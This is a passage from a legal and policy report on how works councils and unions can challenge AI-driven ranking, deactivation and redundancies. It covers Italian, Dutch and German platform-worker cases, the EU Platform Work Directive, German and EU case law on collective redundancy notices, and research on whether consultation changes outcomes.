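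That position would still make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, though Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that the Council's press release does not specify how much easier. The text would also confirm that organisations can rely on a "legitimate interest" to develop and run AI with personal data, subject to safeguards and a right to object. An employer could cite this when training a ranking model on staff records, but would still have to weigh its interest against the employees' interests.

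None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that.

### Trade secrets and scores nobody can explain

Suppliers have good reason to keep their models secret from competitors, and an employer that bought a ranking program may not know how it works. German law addresses much of the suppliers' concern through a duty of confidentiality. Works council members and the council's expert may not reveal or use business secrets that the employer has expressly declared confidential, and this duty continues after members leave the council.

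The council's right to request the documents it needs also has no exception for business secrets, unlike the finance committee's, so the insurer should find it hard to refuse to disclose the weights. If the insurer's contract with the supplier forbids disclosure, the insurer is at fault for not negotiating access before buying.

Some of this can also go into a works agreement. *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide to such agreements from the digital industry association Bitkom, has sections on the rights of affected people and the works council's powers to check systems. Bitkom opposes new labour legislation on AI but evidently accepts that employers and works councils may need to settle these points.

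A model that nobody can explain is a more serious problem. In Britain, Estée Lauder used automated video interviews when choosing make-up artists for redundancy. Three who lost their jobs challenged the outcome, and the company settled with them in 2022. The settlement left open whether the software's assessment was a fair reason to keep one artist rather than another. British law has no fixed list of social criteria like Germany's, so a British worker may have to challenge the assessment, which is difficult if she cannot find out how the software produced it.

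Petra's position is much easier because German law requires the insurer to justify the result. If the insurer cannot defend dismissing her and keeping Jonas under the social criteria, the model's accuracy and secrecy do not matter. The insurer can give lawful reasons without explaining how the model works, which also answers the complaint that explaining AI is technically impossible. An employer that cannot give such reasons should not use the ranking.

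However, a duty to justify individual results does not reveal every fault. A program that counts absences might rank many disabled handlers slightly too low, while each decision could look defensible by itself. Representatives could ask the insurer to rerun the ranking without absences and report how many of the 60 names change. If 14 change, absences strongly affect the ranking, and representatives can ask how many of those 14 people have a disability or a long-term illness. The insurer can run this test without revealing any code.

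Social selection does not protect the two handlers whom the insurer later dismisses for low weekly scores, because they are dismissed for their performance. The insurer should be able to show which files they handled badly and explain what was wrong with the work. If it can produce only the score, neither the works council nor a judge can tell whether the handlers did poor work or the program scored it wrongly.

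## Court cases on platform workers managed by algorithm

When the insurer dismisses a claims handler over her weekly score, she has an employment contract and a manager whom a judge can question. A food courier may have neither, because software offers her deliveries, scores her and can close her account, often with no manager involved, and the company may say that she is self-employed. If a court agrees, most of the consultation rights that protect the handlers do not cover her.

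The way platform work is done can be hard to reconcile with self-employment. In a case before the Tribunale di Palermo (2023), an app gave riders the expected time for each trip, instructions such as leaving the food at the door, and the method of payment.

Many of the leading cases on platform workers' collective rights come from Italy, where unions have two advantages. Italian law extends employees' protections to people who are self-employed on paper but whose work a client organises. Unions can also bring a fast claim for "anti-union conduct", in which a judge gives a first decision that the company can contest in fuller proceedings. In a case before the Tribunale di Torino (2023), a platform argued that this procedure covered only disputes involving employees. Courts in Turin, Palermo and Milan have nevertheless used it against platforms that withheld information about their algorithms,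 according to *Controvento* (2026), a manual by NIdiL CGIL, the CGIL confederation's union for precarious workers.

### Rankings that penalise illness and strikes

In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled on the ranking that the delivery company Deliveroo used to decide which riders could choose their shifts first. Riders who missed booked shifts fell in the ranking, even if they had been ill or on strike. CGIL unions sued under anti-discrimination law and won, because treating all absences alike penalised riders who were absent for a protected reason.

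NIdiL CGIL calls this the first European ruling to recognise algorithmic discrimination in the management of riders. It gives much of the credit to Antonio Prisco, a rider and union activist from Naples. For months he recorded in a notebook how the platform assigned orders, how long riders waited, and what scores and penalties they received. He also collected screenshots and chat messages from other riders. With this evidence, the unions could challenge the ranking without first obtaining its code.

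Italy's data protection authority later penalised a similar practice at Foodinho, which runs Glovo's deliveries in Italy. In 2021 it fined the company €2.6 million over scores that fell when riders were ill, unavailable or on strike. In 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million over practices including constant location tracking, facial recognition and algorithmic decisions that riders could not contest.

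The insurer's redundancy ranking would have much the same flaw if it counted sick days like any other absence.

### A union's right to the parameters

Since 2022, Italian employers have had to tell workers and unions about automated systems that affect hiring, management or evaluation. They must disclose a system's purpose, logic and parameters, and how they check and correct its decisions. Unions have their own right to this information and do not need a rider to request it for them.

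CGIL unions sued Uber Eats Italy in Palermo on 19 January 2023 for withholding information about its algorithm. According to the order of the Tribunale di Palermo (2023), they also complained that the company would not recognise a safety representative whom riders had elected, or hand over its risk assessment. On 31 March, the court found that withholding the information about the algorithm was anti-union conduct.

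The same court ruled against Glovo on this point on 20 June, but the unions lost another part of the case. According to *Rivendicazioni sindacali e nuovi diritti* (Sgroi, 2023), Glovo did not have to recognise a workplace representative from unions that had not taken part in negotiating the collective agreement the company applied. The unions could therefore find out how the software chose riders, but they had no recognised representative to raise the matter with managers.

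Italian courts have ordered Glovo and Uber Eats to disclose details of their algorithms, including the parameters, the data used and the risk of discrimination. The union NIdiL CGIL reports that courts have also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information where workers' fundamental rights are at stake. These rulings give Italian unions roughly the same information that a Spanish works council can demand.

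The right does not let a union change the parameters, though the manual treats bargaining over the algorithm as the obvious next step. Disputes over the right can also take a long time to settle. The manual lists a December 2025 judgment confirming the finding against Glovo, two and a half years after the first decision. A platform can update its software many times in that period, so a union probably needs to keep asking for current information.

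### Deactivated drivers and token human review

In Amsterdam, drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, relied instead on their individual rights under the GDPR. With support from the App Drivers and Couriers Union, they asked for their data and an explanation of automated decisions about them. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. The district court accepted Uber's argument that these decisions were not solely automated because its staff had reviewed the cases.

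In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was more than symbolic, and that drivers were entitled to information about the decisions. A company that relies on human review should therefore be able to show what the reviewer examined and that the reviewer could have reached a different conclusion.

The ruling did more to help the drivers get evidence than to help them get their jobs back. A driver who receives an explanation may learn that the company confused two trips or misread a location signal, and can then challenge the deactivation. But the explanation does not by itself restore the account, and it gives other drivers no say in how the fraud system works.

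### Whether Uber Eats had to consult before leaving Italy

In June 2023 Uber announced that it would stop delivering food in Italy because the business had grown less than expected. About 4,000 active riders lost their work, according to a union statement quoted in AFP's *Italy court condemns Uber Eats over 4,000 layoffs* (2023). Uber, not its software, made the decision to leave, but because it managed its riders through an app, it could end their work by disconnecting them. It treated this as ending thousands of separate contracts with self-employed people.

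Three CGIL unions sued Uber Eats Italy on 14 July. The decree of the Tribunale di Milano (2023) shows that they accused the company of ignoring three duties:

- to inform and consult unions under the Italian law that implements Directive 2002/14/EC
- to follow a special procedure for closures, which a 2021 law requires of larger employers planning at least 50 dismissals
- to consult on collective redundancies.

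The unions asked the judge to cancel the terminations and make Uber Eats go through the consultations in order. They also wanted €40,000 in damages and €5,000 for each day of delay. Uber Eats asked the judge to reject all of these claims and disputed the unions' right to sue. On that right, the judge held that the fast procedure protects the freedom of all workers and unions, so the unions were not limited to acting for their own members.

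The main dispute was whether the riders were employees. Relying on EU case law, the judge said that someone whose independence is fictitious can still be a worker, whatever the contract says. This answered the usual argument that riders are not employees because they can choose whether and when to work. He contrasted the riders' situation with a 2020 case in which a courier could send a substitute, turn down jobs, work for competitors and largely set his own hours. A right to refuse work means less if using it can lead to suspension, and he also cited a French ruling about an Uber driver, in which the court noted that Uber could temporarily suspend drivers who refused three trips.

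He concluded that the Uber Eats riders were employees. In case he decided otherwise, the unions had proposed questions to the EU's Court of Justice about whether the two consultation directives cover platform workers who may decline a job but must work within a ranking system that affects their access to future jobs. The finding of employment made those questions unnecessary in this case, but they still matter for riders whom another court considers self-employed or places in Italy's intermediate category of people whose work a client organises.

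On 28 September, eleven weeks after the unions sued, the judge partly upheld their claims. He ordered Uber Eats to revoke all the terminations and begin the closure and collective redundancy procedures, as L&E Global (2023), an alliance of employment law firms, reported. After examining how the platform directed its riders in practice, the judge treated their disconnection as a mass dismissal, which meant the company should have consulted first.

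The company said the next day that it would appeal, according to ANSA's *Uber Eats to appeal ruling that 4,000 layoffs illegal* (2023). NIdiL CGIL lists a judgment of 11 March 2024 in which the Milan court confirmed the finding of anti-union conduct.

In an earlier case before the Tribunale di Firenze (2021), the unions had similarly argued that a platform should have consulted them when it ended all its riders' contracts early in October 2020. A Florence judge had refused in February 2021 to apply the anti-union procedure to riders whose work was organised by a client but who were not employees in the strict sense. The Milan judge avoided this problem by deciding the riders' status first. *Condotta antisindacale e piattaforme digitali* (Battista, 2024) describes the Milan decision as another step towards treating couriers as employees.

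The ruling's application of the special closure law is more open to criticism. Faioli (2024) argues that this law does not work, especially for digital platforms, and may be unconstitutional. It was written for companies closing or relocating plants, so applying it to an app is awkward. But the duty to consult on collective redundancies comes from a separate law and would remain even without the closure law.

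Cancelling the terminations is a strong remedy in principle because it restores consultation before dismissal, but its practical value was probably smaller. Uber had already decided to leave the Italian market, and neither procedure lets a union prevent a closure. Talks in October could still deal with compensation or help in finding other work, but would have had little chance of saving the service.

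The ruling does not help riders whose accounts a platform closes one by one because of low ratings or suspected fraud. Like the insurer's low-score dismissals, these closures fall outside the Collective Redundancies Directive, so the riders have to rely on rights like those used in the Bologna, Palermo and Amsterdam cases.

### Where German couriers can elect a works council

In Germany, couriers for the delivery service Lieferando were in a dispute over where they could elect a works council. Their status as employees was not in question. Lieferando ran some cities as hubs, with offices and coordinators, and others as "remote cities", where it employed only couriers and communicated with them mainly through an app and by email.

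Lieferando couriers in Kiel, one of the company's remote cities, elected a works council in March 2023. Their coordinators worked in a hub in another city and dealt with sick notes and holidays, adjusted shifts, and decided on warnings and dismissals for the hub and two remote cities together. Lieferando challenged the election, arguing that Kiel was not an establishment that could have its own council.

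Lower courts disagreed about whether couriers managed by app in a distinct delivery area could elect their own works council. In April 2024 a court in Aachen held that they could (Arbeitsgericht Aachen, *Mittels App eingesetzte Auslieferungsfahrer in einem abgrenzbaren Liefergebiet können einen eigenständigen Betriebsrat*, 2024). But on 28 January 2026 the Federal Labour Court took the opposite view in three cases (Eurofound, 2026).

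The Kiel judgment, Bundesarbeitsgericht's *7 ABR 26/24* (2026), explains that an establishment needs unified management with control over the essential decisions about staff. Part of an establishment needs at least some management of its own to qualify for a separate council. The works councils argued that this definition was outdated and that couriers' shared interests should be enough. The judges replied that a council needs a counterpart with the power to decide, and that shared interests were too uncertain and changeable to define where a council could exist. They said the legislature must write a different definition if digital work requires one.

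heise online's *Federal Labor Court* describes the problem as a lack of fixed management on site. The judgment is slightly more generous than that, because managers can sit elsewhere if they run the area as a separate unit. Kiel failed because its coordinators managed several cities together. In May 2026 the same court accepted that part of a business can qualify for a works council even if its main establishment is abroad, according to National Law Review's *German Works Council Rights Apply to Domestic Sites With Foreign Headquarters* (2026).

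The employer can still influence where couriers can vote, since it decides how to organise its managers. Kliemt (2026), the law firm that represented Lieferando, welcomed the fact that representation continues to follow the organisation the employer has created. Assigning one coordinator to Kiel alone might make a local council possible, but an employer has little reason to do so.

Kiel's couriers may still be represented by a works council. A Hamburg court ruled in November 2023 that Kiel belonged to the hub's establishment, and that decision was under appeal. If the ruling stands, the couriers can vote for the hub's council, which had supported them in the case. A central works council would probably handle codetermination over a company-wide app even if Kiel had its own council. Not having one may therefore matter more for everyday questions, such as shifts and individual dismissals, where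 a representative who works in Kiel would know more about what had happened.

The Bundesarbeitsgericht did not settle whether the Kiel election was invalid, although The Left Berlin's *More bad news for Lieferando works councils* reported that the court had declared the elections invalid. The court sent the Kiel part of the case back because Lieferando had not properly proved that the employee who filed its challenge had authority to do so before the two-week deadline. If he lacked authority, the challenge fails and the election stands, even though Kiel should not have had its own council.

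The judges also refused to apply the Court of Justice's rulings on what counts as an establishment under the Collective Redundancies Directive, because those rulings concern a different law. A delivery area might therefore be an establishment for counting redundancies but not for electing the council that the employer would have to consult about the redundancies.

If a subcontractor employs the couriers but the platform's app directs them, their council would negotiate with a company that may not control the software. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labour in food delivery. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly.

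### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive turns several of the principles behind these cases into general rules:

- **Information:** Platforms must tell workers and their representatives which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and which data and main parameters those systems use.
- **Oversight:** Platforms must evaluate the effects of these systems at least every two years, involving workers' representatives. The people who supervise a system must have the competence and authority to override it.
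- **Termination:** A human being must decide whether to suspend or close an account or end a contract.
- **Review:** A worker can get written reasons for a suspension or termination and ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.
- **Consultation:** Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing automated systems or substantially changing how they use them. Representatives can call on an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay reasonable costs.

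The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*).

The rules on oversight and termination deal with the problem in the Amsterdam case more directly than the GDPR does, because a driver would not first have to prove that the decision was solely automated. But a platform could still employ someone to approve deactivations very quickly, so courts will probably have to decide how much thought a "human decision" requires.

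The directive gives self-employed people most of its individual protections, including rights to information and review. Employment status still matters because the right to consultation is for representatives of workers with an employment relationship. The directive presumes such a relationship when facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, and the platform then has to disprove it. Riders in a case like the one in Milan would find it considerably easier to establish that they were employees, although the directive contains no redundancy procedure of its own.

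The ETUC feared that governments would weaken these rules when writing them into national law. In its guide, it stressed that the presumption was no longer negotiable (ETUC, 2026). It also complained that platforms in many countries refused to engage constructively with unions, which would limit what a right to consultation could achieve.

Only four of the 27 member states had implemented the directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia the day before, and found that about half of the remaining countries were debating legislation. Haász reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, and that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.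 In *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, Stawiska (2026) reports that unions warned that some countries planned to weaken existing labour law.

Eurofound (2026) reported that the German government had published no draft law by late September but was considering a ban on subcontracting. The delay matters because workers normally cannot sue a private company under a directive until national law gives them the right. Most of the about 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU still have to rely on older laws like those applied in the court cases.

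### What unions and individuals won

The unions' cases had broader results than the drivers'. In Palermo, the unions won access to rules that applied to every rider, and in Milan they obtained an order covering all the terminated contracts. The Amsterdam drivers won information about decisions that concerned them personally. Another driver would have to make her own request, and perhaps bring her own case, even if the same software had closed her account.

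Collective claims were also fairly quick at the first stage. The first decisions against Uber Eats took ten weeks in Palermo and eleven in Milan. That speed comes from an Italian procedure that unions elsewhere may not have. The later proceedings in Palermo show that even in Italy, a company can prolong the dispute for years.

One clear advantage of data requests is that a self-employed driver can make them without first proving that she is an employee. Data requests can also reveal facts that a list of parameters cannot, such as which trip led to an accusation of fraud. A union that knows only the general rules may be unable to show that the platform applied them wrongly to a particular driver.

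The two approaches work best together. NIdiL CGIL advises union officials on collective claims and gives them template letters for riders who want to request their personal data or contest an automated decision. If 50 riders share the data they receive, the union can compare their scores and look for patterns, much as Prisco did with his notebook. It can then ask the platform for the parameters and check whether they explain what happened to the riders.

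## What happens when an employer skips or rushes consultation

A judge in Milan ordered Uber Eats to revoke about 4,000 terminations and restart the process with the unions. Few employers that skip consultation face an order that broad. A German court may declare a dismissal void, but normally only if the worker sues within three weeks. In Britain, the dismissals stand, but the employer pays its former staff extra wages. A French judge can suspend a project until the works council has given its opinion.

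EU law leaves most of these choices to each country, but the Collective Redundancies Directive sets the order in which an employer must act. The Court of Justice ruled in October 2025 that an employer that dismisses people without notifying the authority cannot correct the failure by notifying it afterwards.

### Consult, notify, then dismiss

An employer planning collective redundancies must finish consulting workers' representatives, then notify the public authority, and only then dismiss anyone. The leading case on this sequence concerned a German home-care company that became insolvent in early 2002. On 19 June its liquidator told the works council that he intended to dismiss all the remaining staff. Eight days later he wrote to Irmtraud Junk, a care assistant, to end her contract with effect from 30 September. He did not notify the employment authority until 27 August.

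Under the prevailing German view, an employer could still consult after giving notice of dismissal, because a redundancy counted from the day the worker actually left. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Irmtraud Junk v Wolfgang Kühnel* (2005) that it counts from the day the employer gives notice of dismissal. The court described consultation as a duty to negotiate, and reasoned that it would be "significantly more difficult" for representatives to reverse a decision than to talk an employer out of one it was still considering. An employer must notify the authority before sending dismissal letters, but may send them during the 30-day wait that follows.

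German courts treated a dismissal as void if the employer had not properly notified the authority. In December 2023 one panel of the Bundesarbeitsgericht proposed ending this practice because it thought a missing notice should not undo an employer's decision to end a contract. A second panel suggested a compromise in which the dismissal would take effect only 30 days after the employer sent the notice, and the worker would stay on full pay until then.

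The Court of Justice rejected that compromise in *Tomann* (2025). It held that the 30 days never begin without a notice, so the dismissal cannot take effect. It added that if employers could dismiss first and notify later, the directive could no longer ensure that consultation and notice come before redundancies. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's second panel accepted this in *2 AS 22/23* (2026) and went back to treating such dismissals as ineffective.

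In *Sewel* (2025), decided on the same day as *Tomann*, the Court of Justice ruled that a notice the employer has not completed properly does not become valid because the authority fails to object. The court also said that delaying the dismissal is not enough of a deterrent, so member states need a further measure that encourages employers to comply, "such as, in particular, compensation for the workers concerned".

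### A notice that came too early

*Sewel* began with a pilot who had flown for Luftfahrtgesellschaft Walter, an airline with about 348 staff, since 2012. The airline applied for insolvency proceedings in April 2020. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *6 AZR 152/22* (2026), the final German judgment in her case, gives the dates that decided it:

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 June | The airline opens consultation with the captains' staff committee |
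| 30 June | The airline decides to stop operating immediately |
| 1 July | The insolvency administrator notifies the employment agency |
| 15 to 20 July | The administrator and the cockpit staff's representatives sign an agreement that ends the consultation |
| 29 July | The administrator dismisses the pilot, with effect from 31 October |

The administrator dismissed her after the consultation had ended, but he had notified the agency two to three weeks before it ended. In the notice he wrote only that talks had begun and would continue, and did not describe what the two sides had discussed.

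On 1 April 2026 the judges held that the dismissal was void. They reasoned that an employer has to report on the consultation in its notice, so it cannot send a proper notice until the consultation is over. They also read the 2025 rulings as stricter than *Junk*, where one passage had required only that an employer begin both procedures before dismissing anyone.

Employers' lawyers dislike this approach. FGvW argues that the procedure exists mainly to help the labour authorities prepare for mass layoffs, not to protect individual employees. The Bundesarbeitsgericht had leaned towards a similar view when it referred the pilot's case to Luxembourg, but it now considers itself bound by the Court of Justice's answer. It also no longer has to ask whether voiding a dismissal is too harsh a penalty, because it treats the voiding as a legal consequence of the faulty notice, not as a penalty.

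The administrator could easily have avoided the problem by sending the notice on 21 July. He could still have dismissed the pilot on 29 July and ended her contract on 31 October, and the representatives would have had the same talks about the closure.

The pilot had also complained about the consultation itself. On 30 June, the airline decided to close, 15 days into talks that had at least two weeks left to run. After that, the representatives could hardly have negotiated over whether to keep flying. The early notice was enough for the pilot to win, so the judges, as is normal, did not decide whether this made the consultation improper. Their judgment therefore leaves open the question that matters most when an employer has already committed itself to an AI system.

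### No notice, and a number that was too high

On the same day, the Bundesarbeitsgericht decided *6 AZR 157/22* (2026), the case behind *Tomann*. A trading company with no works council had 25 employees until September 2020. Its insolvency administrator ended the remaining contracts that autumn without notifying the agency. He argued that the company was below the German threshold because it had shrunk to 19 people by the time the insolvency proceedings opened. The court counted the normal size of the workforce instead and held that the dismissal of a man who had worked there since 1994 was void.

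The man had no representatives whom the employer could have consulted. The law firm GvW (2026) explains that a German company without a works council still has to notify the agency but does not have to consult. The employer therefore had no duty to consult anyone about the man's job, yet he won his case under a directive on consulting workers.

His victory also had limited effect. A further dismissal, which he did not contest in this case, ended his contract on 31 July 2021, only four months after the void dismissal would have ended it.

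In June 2026 the court ruled that some errors in a mass layoff notification do not invalidate a dismissal. The insolvency administrator of a lock manufacturer had told the agency that he would dismiss 34 people, but dismissed only 31 or 32. According to Heuking's *Not Every Error in a Mass Layoff Notification Leads to the Invalidity* (2026), the judges asked whether the error had hindered the agency's search for solutions. An agency that prepares for 34 people can easily handle 31, so the dismissal was valid. Heuking limits this to small overstatements. An employer that announced 34 dismissals and made 50 would have left the agency unprepared for 16 people.

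The worker in that case had also complained that the works council received contradictory or incorrect figures, the National Law Review reported. The labour court in Hagen upheld his claim, but the regional court in Hamm rejected it. Because the whole plant was closing, a difference of two or three people would probably not have changed what the works council proposed. Such a difference could matter more in an AI project, where representatives often want to challenge the number of posts to be cut.

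### Talks with nothing left to decide

None of the three German judgments of 2026 voided a dismissal because the employer had told representatives too little or had already made up its mind, but a worker could still try to win on either ground. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *MO v SM as liquidator of G GmbH* (2023), the Bundesarbeitsgericht had repeatedly treated dismissals as void for breaches of other collective redundancy duties. In *Tomann*, the Court of Justice held that an employer may not end contracts without having complied with both its duties, including consultation.

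A worker could also challenge the employer's notice to the authority. The notice must include all relevant information about the consultation, so if it says the talks covered every alternative when the employer had refused to discuss any, it is arguably as defective as the airline's.

It is hard to prove that an employer had already decided when it consulted. In the pilot case, two undisputed dates were enough. A claims handler who accuses her insurer of this would need the board papers, the supplier's contract or a witness. She would also have to persuade a judge that the insurer was no longer considering proposals, which is difficult because an employer is allowed to reject every proposal after considering it.

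The 2023 case shows how little attention the talks can get. On 17 January 2020, G GmbH, an insolvent company with 195 employees, decided to close by the end of April and opened consultation the same day. Five days later the works council wrote that it saw no way to avoid the redundancies, and on 28 January the first dismissal letters arrived. Both sides agreed that the employer had not sent the employment agency the legally required copy of its letter to the works council. The court in Luxembourg was asked whether the duty to send that copy exists to protect workers individually, but not whether five days were enough or what the works council could have achieved after the decision to close.

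Five days may well have been enough for a company with no money and no buyer. All the German cases described here concern insolvent employers, and most had few alternatives to closing. An insurer that introduces AI will usually still be trading, with other departments and future vacancies, so its staff have more to gain from proper talks. They also gain more if a dismissal is void, because the employer still exists and may have work for them.

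German courts can be strict about rushed consultation when the law sets a clear deadline. In *2 AZR 128/25* (January 2026), the Bundesarbeitsgericht voided the dismissal of a severely disabled employee because the employer had not properly heard the representatives of disabled staff. The representatives had stamped the employer's letter to show they had seen it. Loschelder's *Unwirksamkeit einer Wartezeitkündigung bei nicht ordnungsgemäßer Anhörung der Schwerbehindertenvertretung* (2026) explains that such a stamp is not a final opinion, so the employer could not treat the hearing as finished before the deadline. The ruling would help a disabled handler whom the insurer dismissed for low scores, but the court could again decide the case on the deadline alone, without asking whether the employer had taken the representatives seriously.

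### Claims by individual workers

Workers often have to enforce these duties themselves, because their representatives may have agreed to the cuts or have no reason to sue. EU law lets countries restrict workers' own claims. In the Belgian case *Mono Car Styling*, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered workers sufficiently protected if their representatives can go to court without special conditions.

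The 21 workers who sued wanted their jobs back as well as damages. According to the news article *EU law allows limits to individual appeal*, the agreement with the unions contained a statement that the company had followed the information and consultation procedure. The first court nevertheless ruled for the workers, but an employer can use such a statement as evidence against a later complaint. The airline's agreement also recorded that the consultation was complete.

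The G GmbH case limits individual claims in another way. The worker argued that the missing copy made his dismissal void, but the Court of Justice held that the duty to send it gives workers "collective, not individual, protection". A worker is therefore unlikely to save her job by relying on that omission. The formal notice, which follows the consultation and starts the 30-day wait, is different, as the pilot's case shows.

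German law is fairly generous to employees by comparison, because anyone who is dismissed can cite a faulty notice in her own claim. But her colleagues do not benefit unless they sue too. If the insurer sends its notice too early and dismisses 60 handlers, but only five sue within three weeks, the other 55 dismissals stand.

The insurer may then be able to dismiss the five again without a new collective consultation. As the Bundesarbeitsgericht described German law in *Sewel*, an employer has to repeat the consultation and the notice only if the new dismissals reach the threshold, and five would not. The insurer would still have to hear the works council about each dismissal. The stronger remedy for a failure in the collective procedure can therefore lead to five individual procedures, with no further discussion of the software or the other posts.

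### What a void dismissal costs

If a dismissal is void, the employment continues and the employer normally owes the worker her wages, minus what she has earned elsewhere. Suppose each of the insurer's handlers earns €5,000 a month. If the insurer noticed its mistake quickly and a second dismissal took effect four months after the first, it would owe up to €20,000 for each handler who had sued. If it relied on the first dismissal and lost a case that took as long as the pilot's, it could owe each of them 65 months' pay, or €325,000.

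The possible bill gives employers a strong reason to get the dates right but much less reason to listen, because the insurer can avoid the bill by holding its last meeting before it sends the notice, whatever happens at the meeting.

### Compensation, injunctions and the protective award

Section 113 of the Works Constitution Act provides a different remedy, compensation for employees who lose their jobs because their employer never attempted a reconciliation of interests. The pilot made a similar claim under a collective agreement, but only as a fallback if she lost her challenge to the dismissal, so the judges did not rule on it.

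This compensation fits the purpose of consultation better than a rule about notices does, because it depends on whether the employer tried to negotiate. If the insurer dismissed 60 handlers without talking to its works council, it could still face these claims even if its notice to the agency were perfect. It would not owe compensation merely because talks had failed.

A works council would usually prefer to stop dismissals before they happen, but German regional labour courts disagree about whether it can get an injunction against job cuts during negotiations. Some refuse because they see compensation as the remedy the legislature chose, while others grant injunctions because they think the right to negotiate is worth little once the employer has carried out its plan. The reasoning in *Junk* about decisions that are hard to reverse supports the second view. For now, a works council's ability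 to halt an AI restructuring may depend on which part of Germany it is in.

An injunction suits an AI project better than a financial remedy. Once the insurer has dismissed its most experienced handlers and moved their files into the new system, it may be unable to return to the old way of working. An injunction that briefly suspends the project would keep that option open. The suspension could harm the business if the works council used it only to delay, so a judge should limit it to the time the talks reasonably need.

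In Britain the usual remedy is the protective award, which a tribunal can order when an employer fails to consult collectively. In 2005, after *Junk*, the trade magazine Commercial Motor warned employers that the award could reach 90 days' uncapped pay for each employee. The maximum has since gone up.

Even the old maximum of 90 days' pay would have cost the insurer about €890,000 for 60 handlers on €5,000 a month. Consulting for 30 days, the period in the magazine's example of 40 redundancies, would delay the insurer's savings by a month and cost it about €300,000. Consulting would therefore be cheaper, provided that the insurer expected its staff to claim.

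But if real talks took four months, they would cost the employer €1.2 million in delayed savings, which is more than the award. A retraining plan for half the handlers would cost more still. A higher maximum award makes skipping the talks less attractive, but an employer can still calculate the amount in advance, pay it and keep the redundancies. It cannot do that if a German court rules the dismissals void.

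### Two insurers with 60 posts to cut

Suppose an insurer signs a five-year contract for its claims system and tells its board that the system will save 60 salaries. A year later it opens consultation. It gives the works council the written facts that the directive lists, but not the results of its pilot, in which people had to correct one claim in five. It holds six meetings and rejects every proposal in writing. It notifies the agency and dismisses 60 people only after the consultation has ended.

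A second insurer shows its works council the same pilot results before buying anything. The insurer accepts a proposal to retrain 20 handlers and plans to dismiss only 40. But its HR department sends the notice to the agency a week before the final meeting.

Under the ruling of 1 April 2026, the second insurer's dismissals are void for everyone who sues in time. The first insurer's staff have a much harder case. They would have to show either that its duty to consult began with the contract or that the pilot results were relevant information. They would then have to show that the breach made their dismissals void. They might win, since a works council could have used the error rate to argue for keeping more people. But no judgment described here has voided a dismissal for a comparable reason, and the insurer holds most of the evidence.

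The sanctions therefore reward correct paperwork more reliably than real consultation, so an employer that wants to protect itself gains more from having a lawyer check dates than from having a manager who is willing to change the plan. The required order of steps still matters because it keeps people employed while their representatives negotiate, and it prevents the first insurer from sending out letters after the opening meeting. The second insurer could also have avoided its mistake by checking the dates.

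Courts could shift that balance without new legislation. In the lock manufacturer's case, the Bundesarbeitsgericht asked whether an error had made it harder for the agency to do its work. Judges could similarly ask whether the missing information would have helped the works council make a serious proposal. A wrong job title would not matter under that test, but the pilot results would. Employers could fairly object that the test is less predictable than comparing dates. They could reduce the risk by disclosing test results, forecasts and the supplier's contract terms when the talks begin.

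Representatives can also make a later case easier to prove by asking in writing for the pilot results and the business case, and by having the minutes record any refusal. If the employer still owes them an answer, they should be especially careful about signing a clause that declares the consultation complete. The representatives at both Mono Car Styling and the airline signed such a clause.

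## Evidence on whether a say changes outcomes

An employer can consult on time, answer every proposal and still cut the 60 posts it originally planned to cut. To find out how often consultation changes such a plan, researchers need to compare similar employers that gave their staff more or less say. The closest study so far covers German factories that installed robots, but reformers most recently cited a much smaller experiment.

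### The OECD experiment

In November 2026, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality in an OECD experiment in three German firms. Milanez describes the result more cautiously in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*.

An experiment in three manufacturing firms used a simulation of an algorithmic management system. Altering the simulation affected productivity and the quality of the work. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed how the system should operate and agreed on a design that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

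This is evidence against the idea that every concession to workers reduces output. But the participants were judging a simulation, and nobody could lose a job because of it. People who have just negotiated a compromise may also rate it generously. Milanez calls for research with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

For the insurer, the experiment is most relevant to the weekly quality score. Handlers and managers might well find a version of the score that catches errors without penalising people for taking difficult files. The experiment is much less relevant to the 60 posts, because the insurer's savings come directly from handlers' lost salaries.

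### Robots in German factories

Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied 17,721 production workers in 718 German plants. Some of the plants installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018, and the others had never used any. The researchers worked in three steps:

1. They matched each worker in a plant that adopted robots with a similar worker in a plant that did not. Both worked in the same industry and the same broad type of occupation, and either both had a works council or neither did.
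2. They compared how many people in each group still worked at their original plant over the next three years, which gave them the effect of the robots.
3. They calculated this effect separately for plants with and without works councils, and compared the two.

People may stay longer in plants with works councils whether or not robots arrive. That general advantage should largely cancel out, because either both workers in a matched pair have a council or neither does.

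Robots raised workers' chance of staying by about four percentage points in plants with a works council, but not in plants without one. That is a considerable difference, since only about 12% of workers had left after three years on average. At the insurer, it would mean about eight more of the 200 handlers staying.

The councils did not seem to favour particular groups. The effect on staying was about the same for workers over and under 55, and for routine and non-routine jobs. But older workers gained more overall because they found it harder to get another job. Without a works council, older workers' chance of being employed anywhere fell by about three percentage points within three years of the robots' arrival.

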